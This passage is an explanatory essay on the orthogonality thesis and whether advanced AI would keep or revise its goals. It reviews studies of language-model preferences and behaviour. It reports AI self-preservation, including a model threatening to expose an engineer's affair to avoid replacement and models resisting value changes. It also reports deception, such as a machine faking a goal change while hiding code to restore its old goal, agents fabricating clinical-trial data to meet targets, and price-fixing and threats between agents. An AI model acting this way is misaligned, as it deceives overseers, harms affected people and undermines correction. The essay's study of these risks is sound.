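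Humans are evidence against the broader idea that a mind intelligent enough to understand its origins will adopt the purposes of whatever produced it. People understand what natural selection favored, but they still care about the things it happened to make them care about, such as their friends, their children and sweet food. A machine might likewise understand its makers, know that they hoped it would look after them, and still care about whatever its training happened to make it care about.

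## Whether an agent would revise its own final goals

A machine may later be able to examine and rewrite whatever goals training gives it. Much of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis is about whether it would change them. Defenders expect a machine whose goal is to make paperclips to keep that goal, while critics expect a superintelligence to examine such a goal and drop it.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

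In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. He calls this a drive, a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

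Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He thinks preserving goals is in a sense more basic than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as one with the same goals does.

Suppose a machine built to make paperclips is considering a kinder goal, such as protecting forests. It predicts that it will make 100 million paperclips if it keeps its present goal and 5 million if it switches. It judges both options by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. A more intelligent machine would make the same choice, because its intelligence would only make the two predictions more accurate.

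Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal makes an agent worse at achieving it, but the agent no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue anything it wants. One could object that the agent still has the goal when it decides to abandon it. Even if they are right, they have shown only that a superintelligence would not be making a mistake if it lost interest in paperclips. A machine that always carries out the plan with the highest score would still keep its goal in the example, because keeping it scores 100 and abandoning it scores 5.

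Real machines will not follow this rule perfectly. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so one might change its goal without foreseeing it. For instance, a machine that rewrote its own code to run faster could accidentally damage its scoring rule. Dennis adds that engineers may build systems that don't simply maximize a score, and that some of these might change their goals deliberately. An accidental change has no tendency to make a machine kinder, and could as easily give it an arbitrary goal, such as making staples.

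### Being paid to change

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might want to have different goals, as a selfish man might want to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child often expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. An agent might also delete part of its goal to save memory, if that part would hardly ever affect a decision. It might change its goals if other agents can see them and may treat it better for having different ones.

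Suppose a rich conservationist offers the machine 120 million paperclips to adopt the kinder goal:

| Choice | Paperclips it makes (millions) | Payment (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Adopt the kinder goal | 5 | 120 | 125 |

The machine now adopts the kinder goal for the sake of paperclips. It has to trust the conservationist to keep the deal, because afterwards it will not care enough about paperclips to enforce it. If the chance that she keeps it is *q*, the machine can expect 5 + 120*q* million paperclips, which is more than 100 million only if *q* is greater than 95/120, or about 79%.

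Häggström describes a harsher offer. A more powerful AI tells a paperclip maximizer to switch to preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees, it will get 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, in a heap the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximizer agrees. Häggström notes that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, which its inventors designed partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail.

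Miller and colleagues argue that agents would often have reasons of this kind to change their goals. They set three conditions: the agent must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it wants.

In their main example, a machine promises to reward Alice later if she is nice to it now. Once she has been nice, it will have no reason to reward her. Alice foresees this and is mean. If the machine visibly rewrote its goals so that it hated breaking its word, she could trust it. The selfish traveler stranded in the desert could likewise get home if he could make himself hate breaking promises and show the driver that he had.

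Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making machine that changes its goals in a way that protects people. While its programmers can still switch it off, it starts giving their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and it later extends this concern to all of humanity. By the time it could kill everyone, it no longer wants to. But Miller and colleagues also point out that the machine would serve its original goal even better by only fooling people into thinking it had changed. For example, it might hide a virus near its own code that would later restore the old goal.

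The same reasoning can also produce goals that aren't kind. A machine that has to split $100 with someone might make itself hate getting less than $80, because the other party would then probably give in. A machine might also change its goals to become a more convincing blackmailer. In a stranger example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will make them to hurt it and thereby increase the number of paperclips in the universe.

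An agent that changes its goal in exchange for something it values will adopt whatever goal is preferred by whoever offers the most. If a tyrant offered the machine in the table 121 million paperclips to adopt a cruel goal, and the machine would still make 5 million itself, it would accept his offer over the conservationist's.

A series of such changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and agree to value both things equally. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their shared goal, peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, after two voluntary changes that each looked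 like an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by making the first change on condition that it would never make another that was worse by its original goal, though its ally might then have trusted it less.

Competition could push machines to change their goals further. Suppose many equally advanced machines are competing for the resources they need to survive, and any that falls slightly behind will die. A machine would gain resources by caring a little less about paperclips and a little more about being a good ally or a frightening enemy, so every survivor would have to make that change. Unless the machines agreed to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues expect them to give up nearly everything they cared about except survival. The machines' values might then converge on almost the same goals, but those goals would not protect people.

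### When a goal stops making sense

The argument for goal preservation assumes that a machine can use its present goal to compare its options. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. Every plan now scores zero, including keeping its goal, so by its own standard it has no reason to keep the goal or to change it. It might try to save something of the old goal, perhaps by encouraging people to pray or helping them live good lives, but the old goal gives it no basis for choosing between them.

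Losing a goal in this way could be bad for people. If the machine had given 99% of its weight to heaven and 1% to paperclips, then after its discovery only the paperclips would affect its decisions.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that an agent whose understanding of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new terms. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2024) doubts that this can be done satisfactorily. The translation is easy if the new understanding only adds detail to the old one. Someone who wants a full reservoir can still want it after learning that water is made of molecules. But scientific changes are often less tidy. Taylor compares them to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so you have to warp your old map to make it fit. You could look for the translation that warps the old map least, but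 that requires a way to measure warping, and she thinks the choice of measure would be more like a preference than something reason could settle.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that this could happen to any goal. He asks what we would do today if we were given a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could take the words as they were originally meant and conclude that the goal is impossible. Or we could ask what the people who set the goal would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry, which is much harder to answer.

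Petersen argued that a machine would have to learn what counts as a paperclip, with a possible exception for a goal stated in exact technical terms. Totschnig rejects this exception because technical terms rest on scientific theories too. The definition of a meter, for example, depends on the speed of light in a vacuum, so a machine that found a serious mistake in our physics might have to reinterpret the length of its paperclips.

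He is probably right that no goal is completely safe from reinterpretation, but it is less clear that the changes would be large enough to matter. Physicists have radically revised their theories of space and time since 1900, and people still know how to cut a meter of wire. A superintelligence might likewise be unsure whether some strange objects counted as paperclips and still be quite sure that the ordinary ones coming out of its factories did.

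### When an agent has no single clear goal

A machine may have a mixture of goals from the start, as people do. In his 2008 conference talk on *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro said that self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much it values each game before it can choose between them. Bostrom similarly notes that some people might want to change their final goals to make them more consistent.

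An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose a great deal by keeping them. Suppose a machine prefers saving people to making paperclips, making paperclips to planting forests, and planting forests to saving people. It is planting forests, and it pays a dollar to switch to making paperclips, another to switch to saving people, and a third to switch back to planting forests. It is now back where it began but three dollars poorer. A trader could repeat this scheme, which philosophers call a money pump, until the machine had no money left.

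The machine can protect itself by giving up any one of its three preferences, but the result depends on which one it gives up:

| Preference it gives up | Its new ranking |
|---|---|
| Forests over people | People, paperclips, forests |
| People over paperclips | Paperclips, forests, people |
| Paperclips over forests | Forests, people, paperclips |

Each ranking is consistent, so the trader could not exploit a machine that held it. Reflection may therefore lead a machine with inconsistent preferences to settle on one clear goal, but wanting to be consistent gives it no reason to choose the ranking that puts people first. It would have to choose by some other preference it already had, such as how strongly it felt about each pair.

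### Criticizing one's own values

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a general intelligence could question any goal its makers gave it. In his view, a mind is general because it can create new explanations, and this ability also lets it criticize any of its ideas, including its values. People have done this with slavery, which many intelligent people once accepted. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence that could revise theories of physics could also question a goal of making paperclips.

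Totschnig reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He accepts that defenders of goal preservation can partly answer the obvious objections by saying that humans change their ultimate goals because human minds are a muddle, and that people should not assume a machine will share their sense of what is absurd. But he thinks a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has no force unless some further value supports it. It would ask what supports the goal of making paperclips, and would keep the goal only if it found a good answer.

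The answer would depend on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources of value (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects the machine to change its original goal in each case. His conclusion seems least convincing for the agent's own will, since a machine that could create values by willing them could will that paperclips are valuable.

The deeper problem, which Korsgaard's argument also faced, is that a machine can pursue a goal without thinking it worth having. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may still be projecting human self-images onto AI. He criticizes other writers for picturing a future AI as a more powerful version of a present-day program, but he pictures it as a self-critical human being.

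Dennis questions whether a machine needs to be able to change its highest goal. She imagines one that makes paperclips only because they are useful to humanity, and turns to making something else when there are enough. Its highest goal never changes, but most people would say it thinks for itself. If designers could fix that highest goal in place, a machine might be both flexible and friendly. Dennis leaves open whether they could specify human values accurately enough.

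The result of such criticism depends on the values a mind already has, as with Gibbard's Caligula. People who turned against slavery already cared about suffering and fairness. A machine that cared about neither might conclude only that the metal in paperclips would be better used for computers.

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under human control. His argument supports the second conclusion much better than the first. If nobody can predict what goals a machine will adopt, nobody can rule out a goal as deadly as making paperclips.

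### Neither independent nor convergent

Taylor holds that greater intelligence tends to change what a mind values without bringing all minds to the same values. She rejects both of the usual views, that a mind's goals are independent of its intelligence and that all minds come to want the same thing as they grow more intelligent. She calls her view the obliqueness thesis, because an oblique line is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another.

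Part of her evidence is that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice symmetries, such as the likeness between their own interests and a stranger's, and to adjust their values to fit. She also sees little sign that the human brain keeps beliefs in one part and unchanging values in another. Her argument about machines starts from the money pump. Preferences tend to be inconsistent in unintelligent agents and consistent in highly intelligent ones, so at least one feature of an agent's values is linked to its intelligence.

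She also argues that it can be impossible to tell an agent's values from its beliefs by watching what it does. Imagine two machines choosing between building levees, which are worth 10 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise, and planting crops, which are worth 3 if there is no flood and nothing otherwise. The cautious machine thinks a flood is more likely than the other machine does, but it counts anything that happens in a flood as half as important:

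| | First machine | Cautious machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Expected value of levees | 1/5 × 10 = 2 | 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 |
| Expected value of crops | 4/5 × 3 = 2.4 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 |

Both machines plant crops. Every plan is worth five-sixths as much to the cautious machine as to the other, so they always make the same choice, though their beliefs and values both differ. Taylor reasons that if an agent's beliefs depend on its intelligence, and its behavior doesn't distinguish them from its values, then its values probably depend on intelligence too. She thinks this argument is weaker than the one about consistency. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that some beliefs, such as an agent's starting assumptions, may be as independent of intelligence as its values are.

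The obliqueness thesis counts mainly against the no-handicap and independence versions of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor is less sure about the possibility version, and says something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. But she expects paperclips to seem a less natural goal as a mind's picture of the world improves. She also says her thesis does not imply that superintelligences are necessarily good.

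How much the thesis matters depends on how strongly intelligence changes values, and nobody has found a way to measure that. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, which would be close to full convergence, but she isn't sure what question she is answering with that number. One commenter guessed 60 degrees. Another argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values, giving them good ones is as important as ever. Taylor replied that people have less influence than this suggests, because a superintelligence could hold only a translation of human values, which would differ from the original.

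### Where revision might end

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures all possible goals as points in a space. A machine that revises its goal moves through this space, and it may eventually reach a point where it stays. The dispute is then partly about how many such resting points there are:

| Resting points | What happens to a machine's goal | What its makers can influence |
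|---|---|---|
| None | It keeps changing forever | At most, its early goals |
| One | It ends up the same wherever it starts | When it gets there, but not where it ends |
| A few | It ends at one of several goals | Which one, by choosing where it starts |
| Nearly every point | It stays more or less where its makers put it | Almost everything |

The orthogonality thesis suggests that nearly every set of final goals is stable, meaning that an agent with those goals would not revise them. If moral truth moved every superintelligence to do what is right, only one set would be stable. If a few sets were stable, the makers would have to find out which are good for people and start the machine with goals that lead to one of them.

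A made-up example shows how much a machine's starting values could affect the values it ends up with. Let *w* be the share of its concern that goes to people, with the rest going to paperclips. Suppose reflection strengthens whichever concern is already stronger, so that each round replaces *w* with 3*w*<sup>2</sup> − 2*w*<sup>3</sup>. A machine that starts at 0.6 moves to about 0.65, then 0.72, and reaches 0.97 after five rounds. A machine that starts at 0.4 and follows the same rule falls to 0.03 in five rounds, so it ends up caring almost entirely about paperclips.

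Even if a superintelligence would revise its final goals, a critic who expects a good result needs a reason to think that the goals it could settle on are good for people, or that it will start near one that is. Even if there were only one such goal, it could be survival, which Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to produce, or a morality that replaces people with hedonium.

If a superintelligence could reason its way out of wanting paperclips, one that its makers had succeeded in making kind might also reason its way out of kindness. Those makers would then want the argument for goal preservation to be right.

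## What humans, animals and present AI systems show

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but if greater intelligence tends to bring good values, existing minds should show some sign of it. Goertzel thinks they do. He says mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more compassionate. He thinks humans feel for a wider range of creatures than most mammals do because their intelligence helps them empathize with creatures unlike themselves. He sees the same link, to a limited extent, in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. If he is right, this supports the "probably" form of convergence but does little to support the "necessarily" form, since a tendency can have exceptions.

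### Compassion in animals and people

Mammals differ from reptiles in more than intelligence. Newborn mammals need their mother's milk, so a mother that ignored her young would leave no descendants. Natural selection would therefore have favored some emotional warmth in mammals even if they had stayed no more intelligent than lizards.

Intelligence and kindness don't always go together in other animals. Octopuses can solve puzzles, but most live alone and many eat other octopuses. Ants have tiny brains but die defending their nests. They may feel nothing when they do this, but people who hope for a kind superintelligence care mostly about how it will act. Chimpanzees and bonobos don't differ much in intelligence, but male chimpanzees raid neighboring territories and kill chimpanzees they catch there, while bonobos are much more peaceful.

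Humans care about more kinds of animals than any other species does. They run hospitals for hedgehogs and campaign to save whales. They also slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, and less intelligent species could not do harm on that scale. Human compassion has widened much faster than human brains could have evolved. Many societies went from accepting slavery to outlawing it within a few generations. A critic can reply that arguments caused much of this change, and that following an argument takes intelligence. But some intelligent slaveholders heard the same arguments and rejected them.

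Some very intelligent people have been very cruel. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and Hermann Göring scored 138, against an average of 100. This fits the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, at least at human levels of intelligence. It doesn't show how often intelligence and cruelty go together, because people of low intelligence rarely reach the top of a government.

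Railton, however, cites research that links psychopathy to poor attention and planning. Studies of prisoners could exaggerate such a link, because psychopaths who plan well are less likely to get caught. Even if the link is real, it might not extend to machines, which could have excellent attention and no concern for anyone.

### Whether more capable models want the same things

AI systems are easier to study than historical leaders, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and compare models of different sizes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favored whichever option came first.

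They then looked for scores that would predict each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability. If two outcomes score 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are not coherent.

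The scores fitted more capable models better, with capability measured by a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The chance of finding a circular preference, the kind that a money pump exploits, fell below 1% in the largest models. The more capable models also rated gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. These results support Taylor's claim that preferences become more consistent as intelligence grows, and so count against the strictest form of the independence version, although consistent preferences can still be bad.

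More capable models also had more similar preferences, as value convergence predicts. The critics would welcome some of these preferences, such as larger models' stronger opposition to gaining power by force, but not others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable than smaller ones to having their values changed. This fits the argument for goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

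### Why shared values may be inherited

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became more alike because they learned from much of the same text. Two excellent students of the same textbook will agree more closely than two poor ones, because they reproduce it more accurately, including its mistakes. Their agreement doesn't show that the textbook is right, or that intelligence alone would have led them to its conclusions.

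Suppose human writing implies a score for each outcome, and each model learns that score plus a random error of its own. If the shared scores have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of *e*, the correlation between two models' scores is 1/(1 + *e*). That is 0.5 for two weak models with *e* = 1 and about 0.91 for two strong models with *e* = 0.1. The strong models agree more only because their errors are smaller, and they would agree just as closely if people who enjoyed cruelty had written the text.

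After models have learned from text, companies also train them to please people. If the companies with the most capable models put the most work into this, capability and good behavior will rise together even if neither causes the other. Learning from text and this further training can also have opposite effects. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models before and after the further training. Before it, newer generations behaved more like people in psychological experiments than older ones did. The further training made models less like people, and the change was larger in newer generations.

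Researchers could separate the effect of intelligence from that of inherited values by training a series of increasingly capable models on the writings of an imaginary civilization that admired cruelty, without training any of them to be kind. If the more capable models became kinder anyway, that would be strong evidence for convergence, while more skillful cruelty would be evidence against it. A value that appeared only in very capable models, and that came from neither the writings nor the trainers, would also support the critics.

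GPT-4o places a high value on its own wellbeing, which its makers presumably did not want. It could have learned this value from the many stories people have written about machines that want to survive. If the value came from intelligence instead, that would be a worrying discovery.

Goertzel also notes that people can influence language models' behavior through training, and he takes this as a hint that value learning is tractable. He may be right, but this evidence supports the defenders of orthogonality at least as well as it supports him. If training can change a model's values without changing its intelligence, then its intelligence did not determine its values.

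### Whether the preferences matter

Two later studies question how much these scores reveal about a model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison.

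The exchange rates were even less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their scores was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. Some of the most extreme shifts may arise because ratios swing widely when the denominator is near zero, but the typical shift is already large. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from modifying itself outranked preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when the model was writing a school essay. It outranked preventing a death in two regions when the model was writing the video script, and in none in the other settings.

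Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five models, had the preferences that depended most on the setting, while the smallest model's depended least. A more capable model may therefore be consistent within one setting but less consistent between settings. Trhlik and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found something similar in its April 2026 system card, a report on its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model's preferences shifted substantially with who was asking and how. A mind whose preferences depend on the kind of document it is writing does not yet have the fixed final goal that both sides of the debate usually imagine.

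Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, and could predict about 94% of choices they had held back. They then told each model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Sometimes this was one the model had ranked highly, and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of other AI models compared the results without knowing which was which. The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions:

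| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when someone urged them to, but not when the sponsor promised outcomes they had chosen. Their work got worse when the sponsor promised a harmful outcome, so they were not ignoring the sponsor. The models may have doubted that the sponsor was real, but that would have given them little reason to do worse for a harmful cause.

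Models may still have goals despite this result. *Utility Engineering* found that models' preferences predicted their answers to open questions, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. But an outcome that a model picks from a list is not necessarily a final goal in Bostrom's sense. This weakens the evidence that models have selfish goals as much as it weakens the critics' evidence that models converge on good ones.

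The same problem affects the best-known evidence of AI gratitude. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when two copies of the model talked to each other, their conversations tended to drift into talk of gratitude and unity. Nobody had asked for this, so a critic might see it as an early sign that intelligent minds become grateful.

When two copies of one model talk to each other, they have the same training, and each responds to what the other has just written. If each tends to answer a warm message with a slightly warmer one, a long conversation will end with them thanking each other, however intelligent they are. Human writing about unity and gratitude gives them plenty of phrases to use. The models would support the claim that superintelligences will be grateful to their makers only if they gave something up for their own makers' sake, and if equally capable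 models with different training did so too.

### Whether more capable models judge as people do

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gives the critics some of their best evidence. Takemoto asked 75 versions of language models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The cases differed in nine ways, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. He measured how far each model's priorities were from those of the millions of people who had answered similar questions online.

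Larger models came closer to the human priorities. The distance was roughly proportional to S<sup>−0.10</sup>, where S is the model's number of parameters (adjustable values). Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and a thousand times larger halves it. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially if they were small.

This is a real link between capability and moral judgment, and it contradicts the independence version if that version covers judgments as well as goals. But inheritance would also produce this link, since larger models learn more accurately what people tend to say. Agreeing with people is not always good, either. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, and respondents to the original survey tended to favor high-status and fit characters. A model that matched them perfectly would share that bias.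 Takemoto tested what the models say a car should do, which may differ from what they would do if they were driving.

Impressive moral language does not require a large model. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six dilemmas to 13 models and sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to appealing to universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even the smallest averaged 5.17 out of 6.

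Some models also justified their choices with lofty principles that did not match what they chose. Kasat and colleagues think developers' training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers. If so, the models, like the professor of ethics who robs her friends, can state moral principles without following them.

Resisting bad advice is another possible sign of good judgment. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or a majority favored a certain answer. More capable models were less likely to abandon a correct answer on questions of fact, but capability made no difference on moral questions. The moral questions were a weak test, however, because even before this pressure the models agreed with the official answers only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The study also did not include the most capable models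 of 2026.

Other comparisons of model sizes are just as mixed. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) finds no systematic link in three model families between a model's size and its willingness to accept limits on human rights. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) finds that larger models that can process images are not reliably better at maintaining their moral judgments. In one family, the larger models sometimes changed their judgments more easily when a user contradicted them.

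*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports results from an economic game in which each player can keep money or put it into a shared fund that benefits everyone. In the final round, the two smallest models in the Qwen3 family still contributed everything, the next model up in size contributed half, and the largest contributed nothing. The largest was also the closest to humans in a game that tests strategic thinking. In the older Qwen2.5 family, however, the larger model contributed more than the smaller one. If intelligence alone made models generous, the larger models should have contributed more in both families.

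### Whether more capable models act well

A model's answers to questions about ethics matter less than how it behaves when doing the right thing would make it fail. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 advanced models on 40 simulated jobs in which the honest result fell short of a target. One job was to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file had test results low enough to qualify. One model decided, without evidence, that the other 25 results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with invented results that met the limit.

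The models did something of this kind in 0% to 62.8% of their runs, and most did so in at least a quarter. Grok 4.20 had the most violations, while Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, although its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. Newer models did worse than their predecessors in four product families and better in five. Size made no consistent difference either. The larger model had more violations in one family (36% against 29%, a gap that could be chance) and fewer in another (29% against 44%).

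When the researchers later showed models a record of what they had done, some judged it unethical. An AI that can recognize fraud and commit it anyway is dangerous even if, as a moral internalist could say, its moral judgment isn't sincere. But not every advanced model cheats under pressure, since at least one of the 12 hardly ever did. These highly capable models behaved very differently from one another, which fits the orthogonality thesis. The study used AI models as judges, and because it did not test the effects of different training methods, it doesn't show why Claude and Grok behaved so differently.

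Competition brings out some of the same behavior. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty. About 12.6% of the emails contained falsehoods, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. In one, an agent proposed to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water. Agents were more likely to write such emails when they were short of stock or had just received one. The better businesses were no more or less honest than the others.

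*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) ranks 14 models by task alignment, roughly how well a model acts on what its user wants, and finds that more capable models tended to be better aligned. Differences in capability accounted for 43% of the differences in alignment on one set of tasks and 50% on another. In both, a further 39% was unrelated to capability. This is evidence against the independence version, but it gives little support to convergence on a morality humans endorse, because a model that helped a poisoner would also be acting on what its user wanted.

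Developers do not rely on capability to make their models behave well. The Claude Opus 4 system card also describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Still, the test revealed a serious fault in the conduct of one of a leading developer's most advanced models at the time.

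### Changing a model's values but not its abilities

The studies so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. A better test is to change one model's values and see whether its abilities change too.

Researchers have done this by accident as well as on purpose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means training them further, on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this research, says that such training can make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm or society. The model may still refuse plainly harmful requests, so its safeguards haven't simply stopped working. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*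 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since it is much stronger on some questions than on others.

Values therefore seem to come in bundles. One plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who secretly sabotage others' software tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so a model that learns to write like a saboteur may pick up those traits too.

This partly supports critics such as Railton, who doubt that engineers can change one part of a mind without affecting the others. It also makes the buildability version less certain, since a builder who wants one particular value may get several others with it. But these experiments mostly show links between values. To show that intelligence brings good values, the critics need a link between values and intelligence, so that a model would become less able if its values got worse.

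*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examines whether models that became misaligned also became less capable. The models had been trained on claims that contradicted what they had already learned, about Brexit in one case and the Cannabis Act in another. Their scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within about one point of the original model's, but they scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than models given similar training on true claims. This drop could reflect a loss of ability, as a critic might argue, or less willingness to follow instructions, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

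*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise finds only weak correlations between changes in capability and changes in four kinds of bad behavior. Models that lost more ability became slightly more prone to each, with correlations ranging from −0.04 for discrimination to −0.27 for making things up. Some correlation is expected for making things up, because it is partly a failure of knowledge.

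Training can also produce a bundle of good traits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained with 5% of its data devoted to encouraging beneficial traits. It did better on tests of alignment than a model with the same amount of ordinary training. It also did slightly better on every test of ability, scoring 76.2% against 71.5% on difficult science questions and 30.5% against 23.4% on programming tasks. A critic might take this as a hint that good values make a mind more capable. If the pattern held in much more capable models, and bad values turned out to reduce ability, it would count against the no-handicap version. One comparison between two models is not enough to establish this, since the difference could have come from chance or from something else in the new data.

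A much smaller intervention can change a model's values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training a small Llama model on 2,700 documents made it more compassionate toward animals. The researchers ran one test of ability and found no difference, which suggests that the model's values changed without it becoming more intelligent.

Dung argues more generally, from reinforcement learning, that engineers can train a system to excel at earning more or less any reward they choose, provided the reward doesn't come too rarely. The game-playing programs that went round in circles for points are one example, and today's AI agents do similar things. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an unintended way to score well without achieving the real objective. The invented patient results come close to this,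 because they met the target but defeated its purpose.

Dung treats the reward as a guide to what the system wants, and that can be wrong. Suppose a game gives a reward for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. A program could learn to run to the right and ignore the coin, and its trainers would discover this only if they moved the coin. This makes it harder for engineers to choose a system's goal, but it doesn't help the critics, because running to the right is not a morally better goal than collecting coins.

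The more serious limit, which Dung acknowledges, is that a superintelligence would need much wider abilities than a video game requires. Today's most general systems acquired much of their breadth from human writing, and they picked up many human values from it too. Nobody has yet trained a system to that level of general ability using only an arbitrary reward, so nobody knows whether such a system would care about anything except the reward.
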